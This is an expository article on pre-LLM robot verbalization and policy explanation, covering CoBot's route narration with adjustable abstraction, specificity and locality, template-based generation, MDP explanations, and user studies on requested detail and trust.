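# Robot verbalization and policy explanation before large language models, and what later systems kept

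## Robot logs, control policies and sentence templates

Robot verbalization is the conversion of a robot's own experience or plan into natural language. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) introduced the term in *Verbalization* for their work on CoBot, a wheeled robot that runs errands in Carnegie Mellon University's office buildings. Policy explanation, a related task, means answering questions about when, whether or why a robot's control program takes an action, across many situations rather than just one. Before large language models became the usual tool, systems for both tasks took their facts from maps, logs and learned models of behaviour. They took their wording from sentences that a person had written beforehand, with gaps for the data.

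### What a robot records

Suppose a robot is bringing a parcel to office 12, and the trip from the last junction takes six minutes instead of the usual one. Veloso (2017), in *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*, listed "Why are you late?" among the questions for robots like CoBot, along with "What happened by the elevator?" The answer is often mundane. CoBots lose time asking passers-by to press elevator buttons, because they have no arms, and looking for another route when something blocks a hallway.

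The evidence is in the robot's log, a time-stamped record that its software writes as it runs. Logs are hard for non-engineers to read. MBARI (2013), a Californian ocean research institute, keeps a log for an underwater robot in which one entry reads "Rudder uart error - getPosition..serial timeout". This means roughly that the rudder motor failed to report its position in time.

CoBot's logs are also very large. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) lists what the robots recorded: motor commands, location estimates and the planned path 20 times a second, laser scans 10 times a second, and any software errors or operator interventions. Over 3,199 deployments between 2011 and 2014, this came to 1,279.5 hours and more than 168 gigabytes of compressed data. The average deployment therefore lasted 24 minutes and produced nearly 29,000 location estimates. None of the listed streams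 records lateness or its cause. To explain a delay, an engineer has to find where the robot stopped getting closer to its destination and work out the reason from the surrounding entries.

The location estimates are coordinates, so a program needs an annotated map to turn them into words. In the map that Rosenthal and colleagues describe, each point has a position, a building and a floor, and some points have labels such as "kitchen" or an office number. Edges connect the points, each with a distance and a travel time. A route is a start, a finish and an ordered list of waypoints between them, which for CoBot are the places where it turns. Linking words to the data, objects or states they refer to is called grounding. The CoBot team first grounded words by hand. In *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, Selvaraj (2017) considered this impractical for large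 or changing buildings.

### How a controller chooses

A controller is the program that selects a robot's actions, whether engineers coded it by hand or the robot learned it. Its policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action. According to Biswas and Veloso's *Localization and Navigation of the CoBots Over Long-term Deployments* (2013), CoBot's navigation software computes a policy over a graph of the building, derives motion commands from that policy, and then adjusts the commands to steer around obstacles. A policy contains more than a route because it also covers situations that never come up on a given trip.

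Many policies come from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. The model has four parts: the states the robot can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

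The parcel delivery fits in a small table. From the junction, the robot can reach office 12 in one minute by a short corridor or in four minutes by a long one past the kitchen. One time in five, a cleaning cart blocks the short corridor, and the robot detects it only after driving in, which loses two minutes. The robot loses one point per minute and earns ten for a delivery.

| State | Action | Result | Probability | Reward |
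|---|---|---|---|---|
| At junction, corridor not known to be blocked | Short corridor | Delivered in 1 minute | 0.8 | 9 |
| At junction, corridor not known to be blocked | Short corridor | Back at junction after 2 minutes, block known | 0.2 | −2 |
| At junction, corridor not known to be blocked | Long corridor | Delivered in 4 minutes | 1 | 6 |
| At junction, block known | Long corridor | Delivered in 4 minutes | 1 | 6 |

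The best policy picks, in every state, the action with the highest expected total reward. The standard way to write this is Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ ρ(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, ρ the reward, and Pr(s′ | s, a) the probability of reaching state s′ by taking action a. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less; in this example it is 1, so they count in full. Once the robot has found the short corridor blocked, only the long one is left, and that state is worth 6. At the start, the short corridor is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−2 + 6) = 8, against 6 for the long one. The policy is therefore to try the short corridor first and take the long one if a cart is in the way. If the probability of a block is p, the short corridor is worth 9 − 5p, so it is the better choice when p is below 0.6.

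The robot followed this policy correctly on the day the parcel was late. It came across the cart, lost two minutes turning back and spent four more in the long corridor.

### How templates produce sentences

A template is a fixed sentence with slots that a program fills from data. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) gives an example from soccer, "$player scored for $team in the $minute minute", where the dollar signs mark the slots. The survey divides text generation into six tasks, from deciding what to include to producing grammatical sentences. The robot systems rely mainly on three steps.

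The program first selects content. Out of some 7,000 location estimates for six minutes of driving, it might keep four events: the robot entered the short corridor, turned back, took the long corridor and arrived. Next it picks a template for each event and fills the slots, so that "I took the [corridor]" becomes "I took the long corridor", with the name taken from the annotated map. Last, it joins the sentences. CoBot's program used the crudest method, putting "then" between them: "I entered the short corridor, then I turned back, then I took the long corridor, then I reached office 12." Joining them better takes more rules. Gatt and Krahmer show how three sentences about three goals by the same player can become a single sentence about him scoring three times in less than three minutes.

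A person writes all of a template's fixed wording, and a rule fills each slot. This gives the designer full control over the output, but writing templates by hand is laborious, and the method works poorly when the text needs much variety.

The same control means that a template program's output is false only if the data or a rule was wrong. The program does not invent details because they are common in similar texts. In 196 of CoBot's 3,199 deployments, an operator had to reset the robot's estimate of its own location at least once. A narration of the minutes before such a reset could be grammatical and still name the wrong corridor. Selvaraj suggests labelling a robot's speed "fast" or "slow" by a threshold, but a badly chosen threshold could label every trip fast. A content rule can also leave out the one event that mattered, such as the cart.

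Recent measurements of rule-based generation outside robotics support this, with a qualification. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) had language models write a rule-based program that turns database facts into sentences and runs without a language model. Six language-processing specialists checked 100 of its outputs and found no invented facts. They found unsupported facts in 5 percent of the texts from Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, and in 40 percent of those from BART, an older neural model that the researchers had trained on the task. But the rule-based program left facts out of 6 percent of its texts, as often as Llama did, and it failed on dates in an unfamiliar format. In a similar experiment, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), the checkers found several false statements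 in the output of the rules.

The more durable advantage is that people can trace an error to the code that caused it. Lango and Dušek highlighted a random word in each of 25 outputs and asked two software engineers to find the line of code that produced it. The engineers were right every time, taking 9.6 seconds on average. They also fixed the omissions, nearly always in under five minutes each. This matters a good deal for robots because faithfulness (the agreement between an explanation and what the robot or its controller did or would do) is hard to restore if nobody can tell where a wrong word came from.

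### Describing a run, explaining it, explaining the policy

The four-part sentence about the late parcel gives the recipient an accurate account of where the robot went, but it does not answer the question because it leaves out why the robot went there. In Selvaraj's thesis, "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, and adding "because it was the shortest path" makes it an explanation.

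A program can describe a route from a log of positions and a map, but it needs more data to explain why the robot took that route. To add "because it was shortest", it must also have the alternatives that the planner considered and the measure used to compare them. To add "because a cart blocked the corridor", it needs a record of the obstacle and a link between that record and the change of plan. If the program guesses at the link, it can produce a fluent reason that played no part in the decision. Selvaraj's system described CoBot's routes but did not explain why they were chosen. The explanations in the thesis concern an image classifier that recognised which floor the robot was on.

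Both sentences about Fifth Avenue describe a single trip. The recipient of the parcel might instead ask, "When do you take the long corridor?" For the robot in the example, the correct answer is "when I know that the short one is blocked", which describes the policy and cannot be established from the log of one trip. A robot that has never encountered a cart has no log entry about carts, but its policy already determines what it will do when it encounters one. To answer the question, a program has to examine the controller or observe it in enough different situations to infer the rule.

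### Earlier attempts

Several research communities had worked on parts of this problem before robots narrated their own trips. Some of the work closest in form came from RoboCup, the robot soccer competition. Voelz, André and colleagues built *Rocco* (1999), a commentator for simulated matches. It took the positions of the players and the ball from the simulator, recognised about 15 kinds of event, chose the most topical one and announced it with one of about 300 text fragments transcribed from real broadcasts. Veloso and colleagues (2008) later had two humanoid robots commentate beside a real pitch. These commentators could report a pass but had no access to the reason a player's controller chose it.

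Direction-giving systems, in satellite navigation and on some robots, already turned a planned path into instructions. Rosenthal and colleagues considered these systems perhaps the most similar to their own program. The instructions covered where a person should go next, but not what a robot had encountered along the way.

Expert systems, programs that give advice by applying rules from human specialists, got further with the question "why". Early ones such as the medical system MYCIN displayed the chain of rules they had applied. William Swartout, Johanna Moore and their colleagues argued that this was not enough. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report on their project, describes a program that advises programmers to replace one command with another. Only the person who wrote the rule knew the reason, which was that the second command is more general and so makes the code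 easier to maintain. Swartout, Moore and their colleagues instead derived the rules automatically from stated principles and kept a record of the derivation. They also objected to template explanations, which came in only one version, so the system had nothing else to offer a confused user. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, therefore planned each explanation as part of a dialogue and recorded its goals, so that the system could handle a follow-up question. These methods required a system built from explicit principles, so they could not explain a controller that came without such a design record.

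Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, use only the states, probabilities and rewards, without such a record, to find the fewest facts that prove the recommended action is best. Their program multiplies each outcome's reward by the expected number of times the policy will reach it. It then adds outcomes to the explanation, starting with those that contribute most, until their total exceeds the value of every other action, even when all the omitted outcomes are counted at the lowest reward in the problem.

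In the parcel example, one fact is enough to justify taking the short corridor. Delivery within a minute happens 0.8 times on average and earns a reward of 9, so it contributes 7.2 to the expected total. The two omitted outcomes, turning back and delivery by the long corridor, each happen 0.2 times on average. Even if both earned the lowest reward, −2, the total would be 6.4, which is still higher than the 6 expected from taking the long corridor from the start. The program would then fill a template along these lines: "TakeShortCorridor is the only action that is likely to take you to DeliveredInOneMinute about 0.8 times, which is higher than any other action."

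The explanations stayed short on real problems too. For a system that recommended university courses, with 117.4 million states, one or two such sentences were enough in all 182 cases tested. The researchers then showed 37 students three of these explanations each. In 59 percent of the responses, the student understood the explanation without further information, but in 69 percent the student wanted more than it contained, often because the model ignored interests and career plans. Students disagreed with a recommendation 26 times, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 of those cases. Only 11 percent found these explanations more convincing on their own than a human adviser's or the two together.

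Students also kept asking why one action was better than another they preferred, and the researchers extended the program to make that comparison. It still justified a choice in only one state at a time, so anyone who wanted to know when the system recommends a given course would have had to request an explanation for each state and work out the pattern themselves. Hayes and Shah (2017) addressed this kind of "when" question for robot controllers.

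## CoBot's route narration with adjustable detail (2016)

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, who programmed CoBot to narrate its trips, thought no single account would suit everyone who asked. In *Verbalization*, they explain that they wanted long accounts of whole trips for their own work, while other people in the building might want a brief account of what happened near their offices. A person walking beside the robot might want only the distance covered. Their program can therefore describe the same trip in many ways, and the robot chooses one based on the listener's preferences.

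The researchers knew of no earlier robot that narrated its plans and experiences in plain English, though at least one came close. *Robot Language Learning, Generation, and Comprehension* (2015) describes a robot whose software learned the meanings of nouns and prepositions from remote-controlled drives paired with written descriptions. It could then describe a new path in relation to nearby objects, or drive a path that fitted a given sentence. CoBot's designers instead supplied the words and sentence patterns by hand, but their program added control over how much detail an account contained, and of what kind.

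### Three settings, 36 combinations

Rosenthal and colleagues call the set of possible accounts of one experience the "verbalization space". A listener's preference is a point in this space, with a value for each of three settings.

Abstraction determines the vocabulary of the account and has four levels. Level 1 uses the robot's own representation of the world, which consists of coordinates with a building and a floor. Level 2 uses angles, distances and times. Level 3 replaces most of these figures with left turns, right turns and straight stretches. Level 4 uses names from the annotated map, such as office 7416, the kitchen or the 7400 corridor. The researchers call Level 1 the most concrete because it is closest to the robot's data, although most people would find a kitchen more concrete than a pair of coordinates.

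Specificity is the number of details in the account. A "general picture" covers the whole route in one statement, a "summary" has one statement for each floor of each building, and a "detailed narrative" describes every edge, or straight stretch, of the route.

Locality is the part of the trip that the account covers. It can be the "global environment" (the entire route) or a "region" (one building or floor). The narrowest option is a "landmark", which limits the account to events within a fixed distance of a chosen place, such as the eighth-floor kitchen.

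Four levels of abstraction, three of specificity and three of locality make 36 combinations. Selvaraj's thesis sets out what the robot reports at each combination of abstraction and specificity when the account covers the full route:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General picture | Start and finish points | Total distance and time | Total distance and time | First and last landmarks |
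| Summary | Start and finish points on each floor | Distance and time on each floor | Distance and angles on each floor | First and last landmarks on each floor |
| Detailed narrative | Start and finish points, with the time for each edge | Angle of each turn, with distance and time for each edge | Direction of each turn, with distance for each edge | Every landmark along the way |

For a narrower locality, the program computes the same items over the relevant part of the route.

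Few people outside the laboratory would ask for Level 1. Perera, Selvaraj, Rosenthal and Veloso give an example in a follow-up that inferred the setting a person wanted from their spoken or typed request. The example opens with "Near O730" and continues "Start point is (-1.36, 31.22) on floor GHC7". An engineer could check this against a log, but it would not help someone waiting for a parcel.

### From a route to a narration

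The Variable Verbalization algorithm produces these accounts in six steps from a route, a preference and the annotated map.

1. It selects the vocabulary for the requested level of abstraction. Level 4 needs a long list of rooms, corridors and bridges. The other levels manage with a few terms such as "meters", "left turns" and "u-turns".
2. It annotates the route. At Level 4 this means attaching a landmark, corridor or bridge name to each point, and at Level 2 it means attaching distances to the edges.
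3. It cuts the route to the requested locality. For a floor, it keeps the points whose building and floor match. For a landmark, it keeps those within a threshold distance. The part that remains has its own start and finish.
4. It divides that part into segments, each of which will become one statement. A general picture has a single segment, a summary has one per floor, and a detailed narrative includes every edge.
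5. It fills a template for each segment.
6. It joins the resulting sentences into one narration.

Rosenthal and colleagues demonstrated the algorithm on a trip in the university's Gates building, from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. A researcher who wanted a full account of the trip in terms of landmarks would use the settings Level 4, global environment and detailed narrative. The program uses the map to label each point on the route and keeps the whole route. It then merges points that share a label and treats the elevator on the third floor and the elevator on the seventh as one ride, which leaves seven segments.

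| Segment | What the robot did | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Office 3201 | Set off | "I started from office 3201" |
| 3200 corridor | Drove along it, then turned right towards the elevator | "I went through the 3200 corridor" |
| Elevator | Rode up four floors | "I took the elevator and went to the seventh floor" |
| Seventh-floor bridge | Drove straight across | "I took the 7th floor bridge" |
| Kitchen | Turned left | "I passed the kitchen" |
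| 7400 corridor | Drove along it | "I went through the 7400 corridor" |
| Office 7416 | Took the first right and arrived | "I reached office 7416" |

With "then" between the sentences, the narration runs to 47 words.

The researchers wrote five templates for Level 4, covering rooms, elevators, corridors and bridges, starting points and destinations. In two of them, the program picks the verb at random to avoid repetition. The choice between "went through" and "took" for corridors is harmless, but the choice for rooms is between "visited" and "passed", which mean different things. On another run, this random choice could have made the program report that the robot visited a kitchen it had only driven past, even with a correct map and route.

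Someone who walked with the robot on the seventh floor might want to know how far they went. The preference then becomes Level 2, the seventh floor of the Gates building, and general picture. The program attaches distances to the edges of the route, then discards everything on the third floor, so the route starts where the robot left the elevator. It combines the remaining edges into one segment, adds up their distances and times, and fills a single template: "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

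That is about 0.75 metres per second, a slow walking pace. The sentence has only 12 words, but it gives a listener who wanted a rough idea the distance to the nearest centimetre, because none of the three settings controls rounding.

### What the validation measured

To test the algorithm, the researchers generated 24 random routes in the Gates building, 12 across several floors and 12 on a single floor. They ran it on every route at all 36 settings, which gave 864 accounts, and counted the words and numbers in each.

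Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the level of abstraction. Summaries averaged 14 to 21 words and general pictures 10 to 18. In these two shorter kinds, Level 4 versions were longer than Level 2 and 3 versions because naming landmarks takes more words than giving a distance and a time. Most Level 4 accounts contained no numbers, but the detailed ones included office numbers. Narrowing the locality reduced both words and numbers without changing these patterns.

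The three levels of specificity are therefore unevenly spaced. A summary is only slightly longer than a general picture, and no level falls between about 20 and 55 words. The researchers attribute the small difference to their choice of routes. Half of the routes were on a single floor, where a summary is one statement and matches the general picture. But the design would leave a gap on longer routes too. A Level 4 summary of the trip to office 7416 would name the first and last landmark on each of two floors, leaving out the bridge and the kitchen. No setting provides the three or four most informative events of the trip, because the program counts floors and edges and has no measure of what is informative.

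The validation, which had no human readers, showed that changing the settings changes the text, and the researchers claimed no more than that. It did not test whether office workers understood the accounts, preferred the short ones or trusted the robot more after hearing them. It also did not test whether anyone would spend about 40 seconds listening to a 104-word account of a trip through an office building.

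Rosenthal and colleagues justified leaving people out by saying that earlier studies had already documented the need for varied accounts. In one of these, a 2014 study of a robot that gave directions to visitors, Bohus, Saw and Horvitz recommended including landmarks alongside more concrete details and varying the amount of detail along the route. CoBot's algorithm includes landmarks at Level 4, but they replace the distances and turns instead of accompanying them. It does not vary the level of specificity within an account. A listener can ask about the area around the elevator alone, but cannot get a brief account of the whole trip that goes into detail at the elevator.

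### Whether the settings are independent

Rosenthal and colleagues describe abstraction, specificity and locality as orthogonal, or independent of one another. A listener can request any of the 36 combinations of settings, but the settings' effects on the text are not independent.

Word counts are the clearest evidence that specificity and abstraction are not independent. The researchers define specificity partly by the number of words in an account, but their measurements show that abstraction also changes this number. For detailed narratives, the average at one level of abstraction is nearly twice the average at another. A listener who asks for landmarks instead of distances therefore gets a longer answer, even if they want one that is just as short.

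This happens partly because at Level 4 the algorithm merges route points that have the same name, so a corridor counts as one detail however long it is. Adding a printer and a bathroom to the map may add two sentences to a detailed narrative of the same drive. The amount of detail therefore depends on how thoroughly people have labelled that part of the building, as well as on the listener's preference.

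Raising the abstraction level changes which facts the account contains, as well as its wording. At Level 3, a detailed narrative gives the direction of every turn. At Level 4, it lists landmarks and omits the three turns on the way to office 7416. Only people who know the building can work out those turns from the corridor names.

Elsewhere, changing a setting has no effect. A general picture gives total distance and time at both Level 2 and Level 3. When the account covers just one floor, the summary adds nothing to the general picture at Levels 1, 2 and 4. If the whole trip was on one floor, an account of that floor also covers the entire trip. By the definitions in the thesis, a single-floor trip therefore has at most 16 different accounts among its 36 settings. A trip across several floors has at most 27 when the chosen region is a single floor.

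The settings are still useful. Locality works as defined, and a general picture differs greatly from a detailed narrative at every level of abstraction. The overlap matters more for designers who want to adjust one setting in response to a complaint. If a listener finds an account too technical, raising the abstraction will remove the coordinates, but it may also lengthen the account and drop the turns. A program could avoid this by choosing the facts first and then wording them at the requested level, with a separate limit on length.

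### Plans narrated in the past tense

The algorithm's input is a route plan, although its output is worded as a report of a past trip, as in "I went through the 3200 corridor." Rosenthal and colleagues note that the same method can describe a route before or after the robot drives it, and that they do not distinguish between future and past tense. They present this as a sign of how widely the method applies. In the validation, they ran the program on plans for randomly generated routes, so the robot did not need to have driven the routes described.

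An account generated from the plan is accurate enough for an uneventful trip, when the plan and the drive closely agree. On the late parcel's trip, a cart made the robot turn back, so an account generated from the original plan would wrongly describe the robot going through the short corridor. An account generated from the revised plan would correctly mention the long corridor but could omit the failed attempt. At Level 2, the algorithm can use either expected or actual times. With the expected time, the account would give the recipient a time of one minute for a six-minute trip.

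Veloso and colleagues describe a two-week deployment in which one CoBot robot completed 140 tasks, 66 of them across more than one floor. On each of those 66 trips, it needed a person to operate the elevator. If nobody at the elevator helped, the robot could work out which office was the best place to ask and drive there, which saved an average of four minutes over waiting. Helpers sometimes gave it wrong information about the floor it was on. With the Level 4 template, the robot leaves out these details and reports only that it took the elevator and went to a floor.

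The robots also changed their routes because of things they had not observed themselves. In one example from the same work, CoBot-4 found a hallway blocked, and the shared scheduler then sent CoBot-2 another way. A narration built from CoBot-2's new plan would accurately describe its route, but to explain the detour, the program would also need CoBot-4's observation and the scheduler's decision.

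When CoBot had waited too long for help, it filled in an email template with its location and situation and sent it to its developers. The route narration had no equivalent template for being stuck, turning back or waiting.

Selvaraj's thesis describes the algorithm more broadly, as able to analyse log files and live execution data. But the chapter that specifies it lists the same inputs as the 2016 paper (a route, a preference and a map) and also doesn't distinguish between tenses. The method could be given the path the robot actually drove, which would correct the corridor names and the times. The narration would still leave out the cart unless the designers also added obstacles to the data and wrote a template for them.

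Two years later, *Interpretability of a Service Robot* (Perera and Veloso, 2018) described a program that answers questions from CoBot's logs. The program turns a question into a calculation over past records. For example, it answers "How long does it usually take you to escort visitors to the lab?" by averaging the times of escort tasks that ended at the lab. It reconstructs time, distance and path from the recorded positions, so the totals include any detours, planned or not.

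The program was tested on 133 questions from 20 people to see whether it interpreted them correctly. It began with no stored meanings for words such as "farthest" and asked the user about any expression it did not know. By the end, it handled at least five of every seven questions without a mistake or a request for help. Its answers were quantities rather than accounts of what happened on a trip. The logs also recorded whether the robot's current path was blocked, which someone waiting for a late parcel would need to know, but the questions in this study concerned only time and distance.

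### The cost of labelling the map

Levels 1 to 3 needed little beyond the map that CoBot already used for navigation. Level 4, which best suited people who worked in the building, needed a name for every place the robot might mention. CoBot's environment had three buildings connected by bridges, and each floor had its own coordinate system. People had to mark offices, laboratories, kitchens, bathrooms, elevators, stairs and printers, and keep lists of the points in each corridor and on each bridge. A point could be on none of these lists if it was in an open area, or on two if it was where hallways crossed.

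This is manageable for a university that keeps its robots in the same buildings for years, but harder for a robot that moves to new ones. Selvaraj's thesis therefore proposes automatic annotation, in which programs attach words to the robot's data without a person labelling each item. Some of these programs could be very simple. For instance, the robot could describe part of a route as crowded if the number of people it saw there exceeded a threshold.

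The example Selvaraj built and tested, recognising which floor the robot had reached, was harder. CoBot normally relied on people nearby to confirm the floor when it left an elevator. Selvaraj instead had it photograph the scene outside the elevator, and trained a neural network to assign the photograph to one of six floors.

Selvaraj developed the network with only five photographs per floor, three for training and two for checking, so there were 18 training images in total. A large network can memorise a set that small. To reduce this risk, Selvaraj took the first seven of the network's nine layers from an existing model trained on a large collection of photographs of places, and trained only the last two from scratch. The training also used a Siamese architecture, which compares images in pairs and penalises the network for representing two images of the same floor as very different, or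 images of two different floors as similar. A second penalty applies when the network predicts the wrong floor.

The test set was five new photographs from each floor, taken while CoBot carried out tasks across several floors. The network classified all 30 correctly.

This was an easy test. Selvaraj took the training and test photographs at a similar time of day, from the place where the robot stops after leaving the elevator. The thesis does not consider the effect of people walking past, and leaves that and changes in lighting to future work. The published version, *Classifier Labels as Language Grounding for Explanations* (Selvaraj, Veloso and Rosenthal, 2018), attributes the perfect score partly to the similar conditions and to clear visual differences between the floors. The test also used only 30 images, so a network that was wrong 5 percent of the time would still have about a one-in-five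 chance of getting them all right.

Each floor has its own coordinates, so a narration program that has the wrong floor can look up the right position on the wrong map and name rooms the robot never went near. Asking a person prevents some of these errors, but the CoBot team found that it doesn't prevent all of them.

Selvaraj and colleagues also tried taking words from an existing program, the object detector YOLO9000, to explain why the network had chosen a floor. The detector names objects in the photograph, and their program keeps those in the areas that most influenced the network, then uses a template to turn them into a sentence. For one photograph of the sixth floor, it listed a pot and a sofa, both "at right center", as the reasons.

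This removed the need to write a description of each floor, but some manual work remained. The detector labelled some walls as electric refrigerators and returned labels as vague as "whole" and "instrumentality", so the researchers compiled a list of 12 labels for the program to reject. The detector found nothing usable in any of the training photographs from the second floor. The rules for describing positions also had faults. The researchers divided each image into nine cells and defined one of them as "top", but the explanation for the third floor places a pot from that cell "at left top".

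The floor recogniser replaced less of the hand labelling than you would expect from the argument for it. It identified which floor the robot was on, so CoBot no longer had to ask passers-by. It did not produce the office numbers, corridor names or kitchen location, which make up nearly all of the seven-part account of the trip to office 7416. Adding a floor also meant collecting more photographs and retraining the network, and somebody still had to label the new floor's map before CoBot could describe a route across it using landmarks.

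## Experiments on how much detail people ask for and can use

CoBot's narration program needs values for abstraction, specificity and locality to produce an account. People waiting for a delivery don't know these settings exist and are more likely to ask "How did you get here?" In *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization* (2016), Perera and colleagues from the CoBot team collected requests like this and trained a program to turn them into settings.

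Other researchers measured whether a description of a route helps the person who hears it. This is different from measuring what people ask for, because they may ask for an account they can't use or for more detail than they need. Khan and colleagues' figures for course recommendations imply that, in at least 28 percent of responses, a student wanted more explanation despite having understood the one given.

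### How people word a request

Perera and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined that the robot had just arrived at their office and that they wanted to know how it got there. On each of 12 pages, they typed a request, read a sample account, and then typed a second request for a different kind of account, for a total of 2,400 requests.

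The instructions never mentioned the three settings, but each question pointed to one end of one setting.

| Setting | Request at one end | Request at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | An account that is easy to read | An account in terms of what the robot computes |
| Specificity | A thorough account | A brief account |
| Locality | An account of the path near the elevator | An account of each part of the entire path |

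In the second question on a page, participants always had to request the opposite of what they had requested in the first. For example, someone who had just requested a thorough account had to request a briefer one. By design, each of the six ends received 400 requests.

The survey shows how people word a request for a brief account, but not how many people want one, because the researchers decided what each participant should want. To measure demand, the team would have had to record unprompted requests from people who worked in CoBot's buildings.

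Each question determined the correct answer, so a program could label the requests automatically. But no classifier could reasonably be expected to infer some of those labels from the requests alone. One published example, "How did you get here?", gives no hint of a setting but still has one of the six labels. Another participant asked the robot to leave out the time and the office numbers. That request best fits Level 3 of abstraction, which describes a route as left turns, right turns and straight stretches, but Level 3 is in the middle of the scale and the labels cover only the ends.

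The researchers tried two standard methods of classifying text. One of them, naive Bayes, counts how often each word appears in the training requests for each label. For a new request, it calculates

P(label | words) ∝ P(label) × P(word 1 | label) × P(word 2 | label) × …

and picks the label with the highest result. The method is "naive" because it assumes that the words in a request occur independently of one another once the label is known. Suppose that "briefly" appeared in 60 of the 400 requests for a brief account and in 3 of the 400 requests for each of the other five labels. Judging by that word alone, a new request containing "briefly" would have a 60 in 75 chance, or 80 percent, of being a request for a brief account.

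Naive Bayes chose the right label for 72 percent of requests, and logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word, did so for 73 percent. Random guessing would have scored about 17 percent. Counting pairs of words instead of single words lowered the accuracy of naive Bayes to 69 percent, because most pairs were too rare in a collection of this size. The researchers found that accuracy rose as they added participants, and concluded that people's vocabulary was diverse but converged on a manageable set of keywords.

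The classifier returns one label per request, although people often specify two things at once. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the robot to describe "exactly" what it experienced on its "whole path", which requests both a detailed narrative and the entire route. A program that acts only on the most likely label changes just one of these settings.

### Asking the robot to revise its account

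A smaller study tested the classifier on new requests. Seven people first heard an explanation of CoBot and the three settings. The robot then gave each of them an account with randomly chosen settings, and the researchers told them which way to change it, such as towards a shorter description. Participants made the request in their own words and judged whether the revised account matched what they expected. Each person did this for all three settings on each of four paths, which made 84 exchanges.

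| | Matched | Almost matched | Did not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier chose the intended change | 32 | 6 | 8 | 46 |
| Classifier chose a different change | 8 | 6 | 24 | 38 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | 32 | 84 |

The classifier identified the intended change in 55 percent of the 84 requests, well below its 73 percent on the survey. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and probably more because the requests came from only seven people.

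Perera and colleagues report that the dialogue gave a correct account in 64 percent of cases. This figure combines the 46 correctly classified requests with the 8 misclassified ones whose results still matched. But 8 of the 46 correctly classified requests produced accounts that did not match what the participant expected. Participants judged that 48 percent of the accounts matched, 14 percent almost matched and 38 percent did not.

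Better classification would not have fixed everything, because in those eight accounts the program changed the setting that the researchers had in mind and the listener still got something unexpected. One plausible reason is that the settings overlap. A more abstract account can also be longer, and a listener can't know this in advance.

Participants also mixed up the settings, even though they had just heard them explained. One person, who was supposed to ask for less specificity, meaning a shorter description, asked to hear about the "whole path". The classifier treated this as a request about locality, so the robot extended its account from the area around an elevator to the entire route. The participant said that the longer account matched. The researchers attributed this to confusion about the instructions. It also suggests that "how much of the trip" and "how much about the trip" are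 hard to distinguish in ordinary speech, even if a designer can define them clearly.

The researchers did not consider a wrong first answer a problem because the user could ask again. At 55 percent accuracy, if attempts are independent, about one user in five would still not have the right change after two attempts. A wrong guess can also alter a setting the user was happy with.

Even when the robot interpreted a follow-up request correctly, its new account could omit relevant details from the first. In the researchers' demonstration, the robot first reported that it had gone by an open area and taken 28 seconds. When the user asked to hear only about the open area, the robot named a nearby office and corridor but left out both the time and the fact that it had gone by the area.

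Some later systems plan for follow-ups from the start. Wallbridge, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generating Spatial Referring Expressions in a Social Robot* that most programs that describe objects for a listener try to produce an unambiguous description. In *The Effectiveness of Dynamically Processed Incremental Descriptions in Human Robot Interaction*, Wallbridge, Smith and colleagues instead built a system that starts with an ambiguous description and adds to it with what linguists call repair statements. The system doesn't have to guess the right amount of detail beforehand, but the listener has to react in a way it can detect.

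*From Woofs to Words* (2026) describes a robotic guide dog that uses a language model to settle on a destination with its handler through dialogue. If the handler says only "I'm thirsty", the robot describes a plan instead of just listing the kitchen and the water fountain as options. If the handler rejects the plan, the robot asks them to rephrase the request. The handler is choosing where to go, so the useful details are those that distinguish one plan from another. CoBot's users were asking about a trip that was already over and had no choice to make based on the answer.

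### Whether an explanation lets people look away

People who share a building with a robot usually have their own work to do, so one practical test of an explanation is whether it lets them keep working. Earlier research that the CoBot team cited focused on other effects. Kulesza and colleagues, in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), studied how explanations affect a user's mental model, or idea of how a program works.

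Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, measured attention directly. Sixty people played the video game Snake while a small toy robot drove across a map about a metre square. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on the map of space. They could not pause the game, so watching the robot closely was likely to make them play more slowly or lose more often. The researchers used these effects to estimate neglect tolerance, here meaning people's willingness to do their own task while the robot drove by itself.

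Half of the participants heard only which squares to report. The other half also heard that the robot "is programmed to avoid the comets" and that they should press the button if the robot hit one anyway. Rosenthal and Carter chose this one short statement over a summary of the robot's path, or of its policy for every square of the grid, because it was easy to understand and remember.

Each participant watched three drives of about a minute each. The robot made no errors in one drive, entered a forbidden square near the beginning of another, and entered one near the end of the third. The researchers counted key presses and lost games in the ten seconds before and after each moment when an error could happen.

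In the early drives, people who had heard the explanation kept more of their attention on the game than people who had not. By the third drive, the difference was no longer significant. The researchers concluded that everyone had worked out how the robot behaved by then, so the explanation had helped only while the robot was new. However, all participants saw the three maps in the same order, so the third drive was always on the street map, and that map may have contributed to the result.

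Participants pressed keys more slowly in the game when the robot made errors, a sign that they were watching it more, but their questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ between drives with and without errors. A designer who relies on ratings to choose between two explanations could miss a difference in how people behave.

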